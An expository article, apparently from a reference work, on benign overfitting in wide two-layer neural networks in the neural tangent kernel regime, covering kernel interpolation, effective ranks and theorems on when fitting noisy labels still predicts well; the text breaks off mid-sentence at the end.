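# Benign overfitting in two-layer neural networks in the neural tangent kernel regime

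## Two-layer networks, their tangent kernel and what counts as benign overfitting

Benign overfitting happens when a statistical model fits every label in its training data exactly, including random errors, and still predicts new data about as well as any model could. Most older textbooks warn against fitting the noise in a sample because it makes predictions on new data worse. Neural networks led researchers to reconsider this advice. Much of what they have since proved concerns simple networks with a single hidden layer so wide that training hardly changes any individual weight. Such a network behaves almost like a linear regression on a fixed set of random features. Researchers call this the kernel regime, or lazy training, and they like it because linear regression has an exact solution, which a trained network generally does not.

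### The puzzle

The experiments that started the discussion used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that networks fitted the training labels perfectly no matter what share of them was replaced with random ones, even though the training settings stayed the same. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that test error rises with this share and reaches 90% when all the labels are random. Random labels contain nothing to learn, so the network does no better than guessing among ten classes. It is more puzzling that, at lower levels of corruption, a network memorises the wrong labels along with the right ones and often still predicts well.

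*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) prefers the term "benign interpolation" to "benign overfitting", because "overfitting" already suggests bad predictions. Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly. The same paper argues that benign overfitting does not contradict classical learning theory. The classical theorems are still true, but their premises fail here because the class of models is not simple and the algorithm does not trade fit for simplicity.

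Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, show why standard generalisation bounds cannot explain benign overfitting. These bounds depend on how complex the fitted function is and assume nothing about the distribution of the inputs, so they must hold even for a test that reuses the training inputs with fresh labels. On that test, an interpolator's prediction at each input misses the true mean by exactly the noise in the old label, so its error above the unavoidable minimum equals the noise variance, however large the sample. No bound that covers this case can shrink below the noise variance. A proof of benign overfitting must therefore use some property of the input distribution, at the very least that a fresh input rarely matches a training input.

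### The network and its linearisation

Write $n$ for the number of training samples, $d$ for the input dimension and $N$ for the number of hidden neurons, the width. The network is

$$f(x;W)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} b_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle).$$

Here $x$ is an input with $d$ coordinates, $w_j$ is the weight vector of the $j$-th hidden neuron, and $\sigma$ is the activation function, for instance the ReLU, $\sigma(t)=\max(t,0)$. The output weights $b_j$ are fixed at $+1$ or $-1$, and $\alpha$ sets the overall scale. Training starts from random hidden weights $W_0$ and adjusts only the hidden weights, so there are $Nd$ trainable parameters.

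Now move each $w_j$ by a small vector $\delta_j$ and expand to first order:

$$f(x;W_0+\Delta)\approx f(x;W_0)+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} b_j\,\sigma'(\langle w_j,x\rangle)\,\langle \delta_j,x\rangle .$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weight changes $\delta_j$ but nonlinear in $x$, because $\sigma'(\langle w_j,x\rangle)$ depends on $x$. This linear model is a linear regression with $Nd$ coefficients, and its features are the vectors $\sigma'(\langle w_j,x\rangle)\,x$, one per neuron. The features are random because the starting weights are, and they stay fixed in the linear model.

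For smooth $\sigma$ and fixed $\alpha$, a rough count suggests that the omitted terms are small when the network is wide. Let each $\delta_j$ have size about $1/\sqrt N$. If the $N$ first-order terms have the same sign, they add up to about $\sqrt N$, and the prefactor $1/\sqrt N$ brings the total to order one. The second-order terms contain $\langle\delta_j,x\rangle^2$, which is of size $1/N$, so with the prefactor they total at most about $1/\sqrt N$. As $N$ grows, the second-order correction therefore vanishes, while the linear part stays of order one even though each neuron barely moves. For the ReLU, which has no second derivative at zero, the corresponding condition is that few neurons switch between on and off at a given input.

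A network can enter this regime through the scale of its output as well as through its width. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) attribute the regime to this scale, $\alpha$, and show that almost any smooth model follows its linearisation if $\alpha$ is large enough and the output starts near zero. Separate theorems establish how wide a finite network must be for the approximation to hold.

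### The neural tangent kernel

A linear model depends on its features only through their inner products. The gradient of the network with respect to $w_j$ is $\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N}b_j\sigma'(\langle w_j,x\rangle)x$. Taking the inner product of all the gradients at two inputs $x$ and $x'$, and using $b_j^2=1$, gives

$$K_N(x,x')=\frac{\alpha^2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma'(\langle w_j,x\rangle)\,\sigma'(\langle w_j,x'\rangle)\,\langle x,x'\rangle .$$

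This is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, of the finite network. It is an average over random neurons, so by the law of large numbers it settles down as $N$ grows. With $\alpha=1$ from here on, the limit is

$$K(x,x')=\langle x,x'\rangle\;\mathbb E_w\big[\sigma'(\langle w,x\rangle)\,\sigma'(\langle w,x'\rangle)\big].$$

(Authors who put their inputs on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ often divide by $d$ as well.)

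In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced and named the kernel. They proved that for fully connected networks of any depth, the random kernel at initialisation converges to a deterministic limit as the hidden layers widen. The limit depends only on the activation, the depth and the variance of the initial weights. They also proved that for least-squares training, the kernel stays at that limit over any fixed training time. This second theorem assumes an activation with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU, though they thought the condition was probably unnecessary.

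Jacot and colleagues train every layer. In a two-layer network, training the output weights adds a second term to the kernel, $\mathbb E_w[\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)\sigma(\langle w,x'\rangle)]$. Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, omit this term and explain that it matters little when $d$ is large, because the output layer has $N$ weights and the hidden layer has $Nd$. Their proofs also extend to training both layers, with heavier notation.

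For the ReLU without a bias term the kernel has a closed form. The derivative $\sigma'$ is 1 when a neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the expectation is simply the fraction of random directions $w$ that switch on for both inputs. Take two inputs of length one at angle $\theta$. In the plane that contains them, each input turns on a half-circle of directions, and the two half-circles overlap in an arc of length $\pi-\theta$ out of $2\pi$. Hence

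$$K(x,x')=\cos\theta\;\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi},\qquad \theta=\arccos\langle x,x'\rangle,$$

which is the formula in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019). Ju, Lin and Shroff (2021), in *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models*, reach the same expression by counting, in a finite network, the neurons that both inputs activate and letting the width grow.

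At $60°$ the cosine is $1/2$ and the shared fraction is $1/3$, so $K=1/6$. An input paired with itself gives $K=1/2$. Two inputs at $60°$ are therefore a third as similar under the kernel as an input is to itself, compared with half as similar under the plain inner product. The kernel is zero for inputs at a right angle.

### Where gradient descent ends up

Suppose for now that the network is initially the zero function. Let $\Phi$ be the $n \times Nd$ matrix whose rows are the gradients at the training inputs, and let $a$ be the vector of weight changes. Fitting the labels $y$ exactly means solving $\Phi a=y$. When $Nd$ exceeds $n$ and the rows are linearly independent, this equation has infinitely many solutions. They can give very different predictions away from the training data, so a further criterion is needed to select one.

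Gradient descent does so without any explicit instruction. The gradient of the squared training error is proportional to $\Phi^\top(\Phi a-y)$, which is always a combination of the rows of $\Phi$. Starting from $a=0$, every step stays in the span of those rows, and so does the limit $\hat a$. Any other exact solution has the form $\hat a+v$ with $\Phi v=0$. Such a $v$ is perpendicular to every row and therefore to $\hat a$, so $\|\hat a+v\|^2=\|\hat a\|^2+\|v\|^2$. Gradient descent has found the shortest solution, the minimum-norm interpolator:

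$$\hat a=\Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}y,\qquad \hat f(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}y .$$

In the second formula, $K(X,X)=\Phi\Phi^\top$ is the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and $K(x,X)$ is the row of kernel values between $x$ and each training input. The weights no longer appear, and the scale $\alpha$ cancels. At infinite width, the same formula holds with the limiting kernel.

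Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the vector of training errors $r$ obeys $dr/dt=-K(X,X)\,r/n$. Errors shrink faster along eigenvectors of the kernel matrix with larger eigenvalues. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the predictor at every finite time $t$, and the predictor interpolates the training data only as $t\to\infty$. A network whose training stops early has not fitted all the noise in its training data, so good predictions from it are not evidence of benign overfitting.

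A small example shows how an error in a training label affects an interpolating predictor. Suppose two training inputs are $60°$ apart, as above, and a test input lies halfway between them, at $30°$ from each. The kernel value between the test input and each training input is $0.866\times 5/12\approx 0.361$, and inverting the $2\times2$ kernel matrix gives $\hat f(x)\approx 0.54\,(y_1+y_2)$. An error of one unit in the first label therefore changes the prediction at the halfway point by 0.54, but it has no effect at an input perpendicular to both training inputs.

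### Starting from the zero function

With independent random weights the network does not start at zero. By the central limit theorem, its initial output $f_0(x)=f(x;W_0)$ is a random function whose size is about $\alpha$. Gradient descent on the linearised model then fits the difference between labels and starting output, and ends at

$$\hat f(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

The network has to unlearn a random function from $n$ samples, and whatever it fails to unlearn stays in its predictions.

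Paired, or antisymmetric, initialisation makes $f_0$ exactly zero. Two neurons share each of $N/2$ randomly drawn weight vectors and have opposite output weights, $+1$ and $-1$, so their contributions cancel at every input. Their gradients are opposite, so the two copies move in opposite directions, but their contributions to the kernel add because the output weight $b_j$ enters it squared. The kernel is the same as for $N/2$ independent neurons.

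Montanari and Zhong use this device and explain that, without it, the target becomes the original target minus the random starting function. They consider it more serious that the guarantees that the network stays close to its linearisation also get weaker. Bartlett and colleagues explain why the device helps. Raising $\alpha$ brings a paired network ever closer to its linearisation, but with independent weights it also enlarges the starting function, which training then has to correct.

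### The norm and the ridge penalty

The kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) contains the functions that the linear model can produce with a finite amount of weight change, and the norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ of a function is the least amount that produces it. The interpolator with the smallest weight change is therefore also the one with the smallest RKHS norm. If the kernel has eigenfunctions $\psi_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, a function $f=\sum_k c_k\psi_k$ has squared norm $\sum_k c_k^2/\lambda_k$. Components with small eigenvalues add a lot to the norm for their size, so the minimum-norm interpolator uses them only as much as fitting the labels requires.

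Ridge regression gives up exact fitting in exchange for a smaller norm. It minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2,$$

and its solution is $\hat f_\lambda(x)=K(x,X)\,(K(X,X)+n\lambda I)^{-1}y$. The only difference from the interpolator is the multiple of the identity matrix $I$ inside the inverse, and as $\lambda$ goes to zero the interpolator comes back. Statisticians have long used a positive $\lambda$ to keep noise out of predictions. Much of the theory of benign overfitting comes down to asking when $K(X,X)$ already contains something close to a multiple of the identity, so that the unpenalised fit acts as if it had a penalty.

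### Benign, tempered, catastrophic

Let the labels be $y_i=f^*(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, where $f^*$ is the target and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2>0$. No predictor can have expected squared test error below $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The excess risk of $\hat f$ is its expected squared test error minus $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, which equals $\mathbb E_x\big(\hat f(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2$.

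*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by their expected test error as $n\to\infty$. In the table, $R^*$ is the lowest test error any predictor could reach.

| | Regression | Classification with $C$ classes | An interpolating example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | tends to $R^*$ | tends to $R^*$ | kernel smoothing with a kernel that is infinite at zero distance |
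| Tempered | settles above $R^*$, finite | settles between $R^*$ and $1-1/C$ | copying the label of the nearest training input |
| Catastrophic | grows without bound | tends to $1-1/C$, pure chance | a polynomial whose degree grows with $n$ |

They also apply the three words to methods that do not interpolate. Below, the words cover only methods that fit noisy labels exactly, so benign overfitting means interpolation with an excess risk that tends to zero.

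All three are statements about a limit. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) explicitly defines benign overfitting for a sequence of problems in which the dimension, the target and the noise level may all change with $n$. Strictly speaking, one network trained on one data set is neither benign nor tempered, and an experiment can only show the trend in the error as $n$ grows.

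### Two demands in one word

The interpolator is linear in the labels, so its prediction is a weighted sum $\hat f(x)=\sum_i\omega_i(x)\,y_i$, where the weights $\omega_i(x)$ are the entries of $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}$. In the toy case above both weights were 0.54. Averaged over the noise, with the training inputs held fixed, the excess risk splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_x\Big(f^*(x)-\sum_i\omega_i(x)f^*(x_i)\Big)^2}_{\text{bias: the target}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sigma_\varepsilon^2\;\mathbb E_x\sum_i\omega_i(x)^2}_{\text{variance: the noise}} .$$

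The bias is the error the method would make with clean labels. The variance is the average squared prediction it would make if the labels were pure noise. Benign overfitting requires both to vanish, and one can vanish without the other.

Exact fitting requires $\omega_i$ to equal 1 at its own training input and 0 at every other training input. For the variance to vanish, the squared weights must also sum to something close to 0 at a typical new input. Each label's noise then produces a spike, a narrow correction around one training point that barely affects predictions elsewhere. Bartlett and colleagues describe the benign interpolators they review as the sum of a simple function used for prediction and a spiky function used to fit the training labels. The nearest-neighbour rule does not meet the variance condition. At every input exactly one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the squared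 weights always sum to 1, and noise in the training labels adds $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ to the test error however much data there is. Even when the rule learns the target perfectly in the limit, its test error is twice the minimum.

A predictor that returns the stored label at each training input and zero everywhere else fails in the opposite way. Label noise does it no harm, but it has learned nothing, so its excess risk stays at $\mathbb E_x f^*(x)^2$ however large the training set. By the definitions in the table, both this predictor and the nearest-neighbour rule are tempered, although the first fails because it misses the target and the second because of noise. The example is artificial, but a kernel can also absorb noise harmlessly and still miss part of the target. Mallinar and colleagues' noise profile, which plots limiting test error against the amount of noise added to the training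 labels, helps to tell the two cases apart. The nearest-neighbour rule gets worse as noise rises, by more than the noise itself would explain, while the predictor that returns zero has the same excess risk at every noise level.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes label noise in classification in terms of information. Every interpolator stores the same quantity of label noise, $n$ times the conditional entropy of the label given the input. A benign interpolator expresses none of this noise at fresh inputs, while a tempered one expresses a fixed fraction, so inspecting what a model has memorised cannot distinguish the two. The paper calls a method catastrophic if its average prediction stays wrong on a set of inputs of positive probability. This differs from the definition used by Mallinar and colleagues, so the same method can be classified differently under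 the two.

Whether wide two-layer networks meet both demands depends first on whether $d$ grows with $n$ or stays fixed. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) observes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks assumes a dimension well above the number of samples, although data of fixed dimension are often more realistic.

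## Theorems for input dimension that grows with the sample

Overfitting can be benign in high dimensions because label noise spreads over very many directions that hardly affect predictions. The cleanest theorem of this kind is for linear regression. The results for wide networks use the same idea, with polynomials of the input in place of directions.

### Noise in linear regression

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, studied the minimum-norm interpolator when the label is a linear function of a feature vector plus noise. The feature vector may have infinitely many coordinates. The answer depends on the eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ of its covariance, which measure how much the features vary in each direction. Set aside the $k$ strongest directions. Two effective ranks then measure how many directions remain:

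$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Both ranks equal the number of remaining directions when the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, and both are close to 1 when one of these eigenvalues is much larger than the sum of the others. In general, $r_k\le R_k\le r_k^2$.

Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. If $k^*$ exceeds a certain fraction of $n$, the expected excess risk stays above a constant multiple of the noise variance. Otherwise the noise contributes, up to constant factors,

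$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The first term is the usual cost of estimating $k^*$ coefficients from $n$ samples. The second is the harm done by noise that ends up in the weak directions. The bias is at most of order $\|\theta^*\|^2\lambda_1\sqrt{r_0/n}$ when $r_0$ is below $n$, where $\theta^*$ is the true coefficient vector. With the features scaled so that $\lambda_1=1$, Bartlett, Long and colleagues therefore call a sequence of covariances benign if

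$$\frac{r_0}{n}\to0,\qquad \frac{k^*}{n}\to0,\qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\to0 .$$

An example with 10,000 samples, 100 strong directions of variance 1 and a million weak directions of variance 0.0001 shows how the weak directions absorb noise. The interpolator depends on the matrix of inner products between training samples. In each diagonal entry, the weak directions add up to about $10^6\times10^{-4}=100$. In each off-diagonal entry, their million terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about 0.1 in magnitude. The weak part of the matrix is therefore close to 100 times the identity, which is what a ridge penalty of 100 would add. The strong directions contribute eigenvalues near 10,000, so this penalty shrinks their coefficients by only about 1%.

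The weak directions then have to fit what the strong ones leave over, which is mostly noise. This requires weak coefficients with a total squared length of about $n\sigma_\varepsilon^2/100=100\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. At a new input, each unit of squared length adds only 0.0001 to the average squared prediction, so the noise in the weak directions adds $0.01\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The strong directions contribute another $(100/10{,}000)\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2=0.01\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The interpolator therefore fits all the noise in the training labels, but the noise adds only about 2% of its variance to predictions at new inputs.

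If the covariance stays fixed as $n$ grows, very few eigenvalue sequences are benign. Among those of the form $k^{-a}\ln^{-b}(k+1)$, only those with $a=1$ and $b>1$ are benign, and the sum of their eigenvalues is only just finite. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the number of directions grows with $n$. The main eigenvalues may then decay exponentially, as long as every direction also has the same small amount of extra variance. The number of directions must grow faster than $n$, and the total extra variance must be small compared with $n$ but not exponentially small.

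The theorem does not apply directly to a network, because it assumes that the feature vector is a linear transformation of independent components, whereas a network's features are all functions of the same $d$ input coordinates.

### Why part of the kernel acts like a ridge penalty

Liang and Rakhlin (2020) studied minimum-norm interpolation with kernels that are nonlinear functions of the inner product between two inputs. By Bartlett, Long and colleagues' account, they showed that such interpolators can predict well when the kernel matrix of the training sample has certain properties. Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*, explains that work on this setting relies on an approximation that El Karoui published in 2010. Suppose $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion and the inputs have length one and no preferred direction. A kernel matrix with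 entries $h(\langle x_i,x_j\rangle)$ is then close to

$$h(0)\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+h'(0)\,XX^\top+\big(h(1)-h(0)-h'(0)\big)I ,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones.

Two random inputs in high dimension are almost perpendicular, with an inner product of about $1/\sqrt d$, so $h$ is nearly linear on the off-diagonal entries of the kernel matrix. On the diagonal the inner product is 1, and the nonlinear part of $h$ is no longer negligible. It adds a nearly constant amount to the diagonal alone, which acts as an implicit ridge penalty called the self-induced ridge. For the ReLU tangent kernel, $h(t)=t(\pi-\arccos t)/2\pi$, so $h(0)=0$, $h'(0)=1/4$ and $h(1)=1/2$. The self-induced ridge is therefore $h(1)-h(0)-h'(0)=1/4$, half of each diagonal entry.

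With more samples, the linear approximation is no longer accurate enough, and one has to split the kernel by polynomial degree. For inputs uniform on a sphere,

$$K(x,x')=\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma_k\,Q_k(x,x') ,$$

where $Q_k$ is a polynomial of degree $k$ in the inner product (a Gegenbauer polynomial), scaled to equal 1 when $x=x'$. It represents the $M_k\approx d^k/k!$ independent polynomials of degree $k$ that are uncorrelated with all lower-degree ones. For two independent random inputs, $Q_k$ has variance $1/M_k$ and, for $k\ge1$, mean zero.

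The $n\times n$ matrix of values of $Q_k$ at pairs of training inputs has 1s on its diagonal. The average squared distance of its eigenvalues from 1 equals the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries divided by $n$, which is about $n/M_k$. So the matrix is close to the identity when $M_k$, the number of degree-$k$ polynomials, is much larger than $n$. With $d=1000$ and $n=10{,}000$, the eigenvalues typically differ from 1 by 0.14 for degree 2 and 0.008 for degree 3. For degree 1, the matrix has only 1000 nonzero eigenvalues, each about 10. The kernel can therefore learn the linear part of a target from this sample, while the higher degrees act almost entirely as a ridge.

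### Montanari and Zhong's theorems for finite width

Montanari and Zhong extended this analysis to the tangent kernel of a network with finitely many neurons. They take inputs uniform on the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ and hidden weights uniform on the unit sphere. The sample size lies between two consecutive powers of the dimension, for some whole number $\ell\ge1$:

$$d^{\ell}(\log d)^{C}\le n\le \frac{d^{\ell+1}}{(\log d)^{C}} .$$

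For $\ell=1$, $n$ may be as small as a constant multiple of $d$. The width $N$ must satisfy $Nd\ge n(\log Nd)^C$, so the number of parameters must exceed the number of samples by a factor of a power of a logarithm. The constants $C$ may differ between conditions, and the theorems do not give their values. The activation may be any of the usual ones, including the ReLU. All the results below are about the linearised network. Gradient descent on the actual network follows the linearisation only under further conditions on width or scale.

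**The interpolation threshold.** Under these conditions, with probability tending to one, the linearised network can fit any labels. Solving $n$ arbitrary equations takes at least $n$ unknowns, so the width condition is optimal up to logarithmic factors. With $d=1000$ and $n=10{,}000$, ten neurons have as many parameters as there are samples. Montanari and Zhong also prove a near-converse for nonlinear two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs. If the weights are at most polynomially large in $d$, such a network can fit random $\pm1$ labels noticeably better than chance with a margin that is not tiny only if $n$ is at most of order $Nd\log d$.

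**The smallest eigenvalue.** The network can fit every set of labels exactly when its kernel matrix is invertible. Montanari and Zhong prove that for $n>d$ the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix converges to

$$v=\sum_{k\ge\ell}\mu_k^2 ,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the $k$-th Hermite coefficient of $\sigma'$, meaning the coefficient of the degree-$k$ term when one expands $\sigma'(G)$ in orthogonal polynomials of a standard normal variable $G$. The tangent kernel multiplies the product of two derivatives by $\langle x,x'\rangle$, which raises each degree by one, so $\gamma_k\approx\mu_{k-1}^2$ for $k\ge1$. The sum $v$ is therefore the total weight of all kernel degrees above $\ell$. It is the self-induced ridge, and it keeps the kernel matrix invertible. For $\ell=1$ it is the variance of $\sigma'(G)$. The derivative of the ReLU is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives a variance of $1/4$, as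 in El Karoui's approximation.

**Concentration of the finite-width kernel.** The finite-width kernel matrix $K_N$ is an average of $N$ independent random matrices, one per neuron. After rescaling by the infinite-width matrix $K$, each has size at most about $(n+d)/d$, up to logarithms. A standard inequality for sums of random matrices then gives

$$(1-\eta)K\preceq K_N\preceq(1+\eta)K,\qquad \eta\approx\sqrt{\frac{n+d}{Nd}} ,$$

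again up to logarithms and for $\eta$ below 1. The notation means that for every vector $u$, the value of $u^\top K_Nu$ lies within a factor $1\pm\eta$ of $u^\top Ku$. The bound has to be relative because the eigenvalues of $K$ differ so much in size. In the ReLU example with $d=1000$ and $n=10{,}000$, they range from about $1/4$ to nearly 3 in the linear directions, and for larger $n/d$ the gap is wider. With 1000 neurons, $\eta$ is about 0.10 before the logarithmic factors.

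**The test error.** Let $\rho$ be the multiple of the identity that an explicit ridge penalty adds to the kernel matrix, so that $\rho=0$ is interpolation. Write $R_N(\rho)$ and $R_\infty(\rho)$ for the excess risk of the network of width $N$ and of the infinite-width kernel. Write $R_{\mathrm{poly}}(\rho)$ for the excess risk of ridge regression on polynomials of degree at most $\ell$, using only the terms of the kernel up to that degree. With $\tau^2=\mathbb E f^*(x)^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ and logarithms omitted,

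$$R_N(\rho)=R_\infty(\rho)+O\Big(\tau^2\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{Nd}}\Big)=R_{\mathrm{poly}}(\rho+v)+O\Big(\tau^2\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{Nd}}+\tau^2\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{d^{\ell+1}}}\Big).$$

At $\rho=0$ the network fits every label, including the noise. The polynomial regression has a positive penalty $v$ and does not fit the labels exactly, yet the two methods have nearly the same test error. The network's function is close to a polynomial at most inputs, and at each training input its high-degree part adds a spike equal to the difference between the label and the polynomial.

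Suppose the target is a polynomial of degree at most $\ell$ and the kernel gives positive weight to every degree that appears in the target. The polynomial regression estimates about $d^\ell/\ell!$ coefficients from many more samples than that, and the penalty is small compared with the relevant eigenvalues, so the regression's excess risk tends to zero. The network's excess risk does too, which makes its overfitting benign at a constant noise level. Components of the target above degree $\ell$ remain in the error, which limits the functions a kernel can learn.

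### A ReLU network and a linear target

The simplest case can be computed by hand. Let $n$ be well below $d^2$, so that $\ell=1$, and let the target be $f^*(x)=\langle\beta^*,x\rangle$. Montanari and Zhong show that the linearised network then has almost the same excess risk as the linear regression that minimises

$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\langle\beta,x_i\rangle\big)^2+\zeta\|\beta\|^2,\qquad \zeta=\frac{\rho+v}{(\mathbb E\,\sigma'(G))^2} .$$

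The denominator $\gamma_1$ is the weight of the linear part of the kernel, which has to learn the target, so $\zeta$ measures the ridge relative to that weight. For an interpolating ReLU network, $\zeta=(1/4)/(1/2)^2=1$.

If $n$ and $d$ grow with $n/d=\kappa$ fixed, the excess risk converges to $\|\beta^*\|^2\,\mathcal B(\kappa,\zeta)+\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,\mathcal V(\kappa,\zeta)$, where

$$\mathcal B=\tfrac12\Big(1-\kappa+S-\frac{\zeta(1+\kappa+\zeta)}{S}\Big),\qquad \mathcal V=\tfrac12\Big(\frac{1+\kappa+\zeta}{S}-1\Big),\qquad S=\sqrt{(\kappa-1+\zeta)^2+4\zeta}.$$

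For example, at $\kappa=1$ and $\zeta=1$, $S=\sqrt5\approx2.236$, so $\mathcal B=\tfrac12(2.236-1.342)=0.447$ and $\mathcal V=\tfrac12(1.342-1)=0.171$. The last column of the table uses the same formula with $\zeta=0$, which gives ordinary least squares and a variance factor of $1/(\kappa-1)$.

| $n/d$ | Bias factor, ReLU | Variance factor, ReLU | Variance factor, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
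| 1 | 0.447 | 0.171 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.207 | 0.207 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.088 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0101 |

Ordinary least squares has unbounded excess risk at $n=d$, where it has just enough coefficients to fit the noise. The ReLU network's excess risk stays bounded there because the nonlinear part of its kernel fits the noise and the ridge regularizes the linear part. The variance factor reaches its maximum, 0.207, at $n=2d$. For large $\kappa$, the bias falls like $1/\kappa^2$ and the variance like $1/\kappa$, so nearly all of the remaining excess risk comes from noise.

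For inputs with no preferred direction, the best value of $\zeta$ is $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\|\beta^*\|^2$. The ReLU's built-in ridge of 1 is therefore optimal if the signal and the noise are equally strong, too large if the noise is weaker and too small if it is stronger. The choice of $\zeta$ matters most when $n/d$ is small.

The excess risk does not vanish if $n/d$ stays constant. At $n=d$ it converges to $0.447\,\|\beta^*\|^2+0.171\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, so the overfitting is tempered. Benign overfitting requires $n/d\to\infty$ while $n$ stays well below $d^2$.

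The table gives limits for fixed $n/d$, and the theorem is less precise when $n/d$ also grows. Montanari and Zhong note that the error term due to finite width is negligible only if $n/d$ is much smaller than $N^{1/3}$. In the last row, this requires $N$ to be well above a million. For the term $\sqrt{n/d^2}$ to be negligible, $n/d$ must also be much smaller than $d^{1/3}$. Outside this range, the theorem still proves that the excess risk tends to zero, but not that it falls like $d/n$.

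### Sample sizes near a power of the dimension

The effective ranks suggest what the missing rate should be. In the tangent kernel, degree $k$ supplies $M_k$ directions, each with eigenvalue $\gamma_k/M_k$. If $n$ lies between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, the strong directions are the roughly $d^\ell$ polynomials of degree at most $\ell$, and the weak directions have an effective rank of about $d^{\ell+1}$. The formula for linear regression then gives a variance of order

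$$\frac{d^\ell}{n}+\frac{n}{d^{\ell+1}} .$$

This is a heuristic, because the polynomial features are not independent. Misiakiewicz partly supports it by proving that, for typical targets, kernel regression with a positive explicit ridge has the same limiting test error as linear regression on independent Gaussian features with the same variances.

Zhang, Lu and Lin (2024), in *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions*, prove that the rate is correct for infinite-width interpolation on the sphere. Their theorem covers smooth kernels in which every power of the inner product has a positive coefficient, and they state that the proof extends to neural tangent kernels. It gives matching upper and lower bounds, so the variance contains both terms. With $d=1000$ and constants ignored, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.01 at $n=10{,}000$. Both are about 0.03 near $n=31{,}600$, which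 is $d^{1.5}$. At $n=100{,}000$ they are 0.01 and 0.1, so the variance is no smaller than at $n=10{,}000$, despite ten times as much data.

The variance thus falls and rises again between each pair of consecutive powers of $d$, a pattern called multiple descent. *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants* (2019) first derived an upper bound on the risk with this shape. Misiakiewicz points out that the bound on the variance goes to zero between the powers but is uninformative at the powers themselves, so it could not show whether the variance actually peaks there.

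Zhang and colleagues also give the exact rate for the bias. Write $n\approx d^q$ with $q$ not a whole number, and let $\ell$ be $q$ rounded down. The excess risk is of exact order

$$d^{\,\ell-q}+d^{\,q-\ell-1}+d^{-(\ell+1)s},$$

where $s\ge0$ measures the smoothness of the target. A target of smoothness $s$ has a degree-$k$ part whose squared size is at most of order $d^{-ks}$. At $s=1$ its RKHS norm stays bounded, and at $s=0$ it may be any function with finite variance. Interpolation is benign whenever $s>0$ and $q$ is not a whole number. This looks more generous than the restriction to polynomials of degree $\ell$, but there is no contradiction. With $s>0$, the high-degree part of the target itself fades away as $d$ grows.

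The excess risk of interpolation can vanish more slowly than is optimal. Zhang and colleagues compare its rate with the minimax rate, the best that any method can guarantee over all targets of a given smoothness $s$. For $q$ up to $1/2$, interpolation reaches the minimax rate for every $s>0$. At $q=1.5$ it does so only for $s\le1/2$, and this threshold tends to zero as $q$ grows. For targets smoother than the threshold, fitting the noise slows learning even though it is benign.

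At $n\approx d^\ell$ the variance stays of constant order, and interpolation is not benign for any target. Montanari and Zhong's theorems leave out these sample sizes for $\ell\ge2$. Misiakiewicz calculates the test error there by letting $n/M_\ell$ converge to a constant $\psi$. Degrees below $\ell$ are then easy to learn, and degrees above $\ell$ still act as a ridge. The matrix of degree exactly $\ell$ is neither low-rank nor close to the identity. Its eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, the standard limit for sample covariance matrices with about as many variables as samples, even though the $M_\ell$ features are all functions of $d$ coordinates. Let $F_\ell^2$ be the squared size of the degree-$\ell$ part of the target and $F_{>\ell}^2$ that of everything above it. The excess risk converges to

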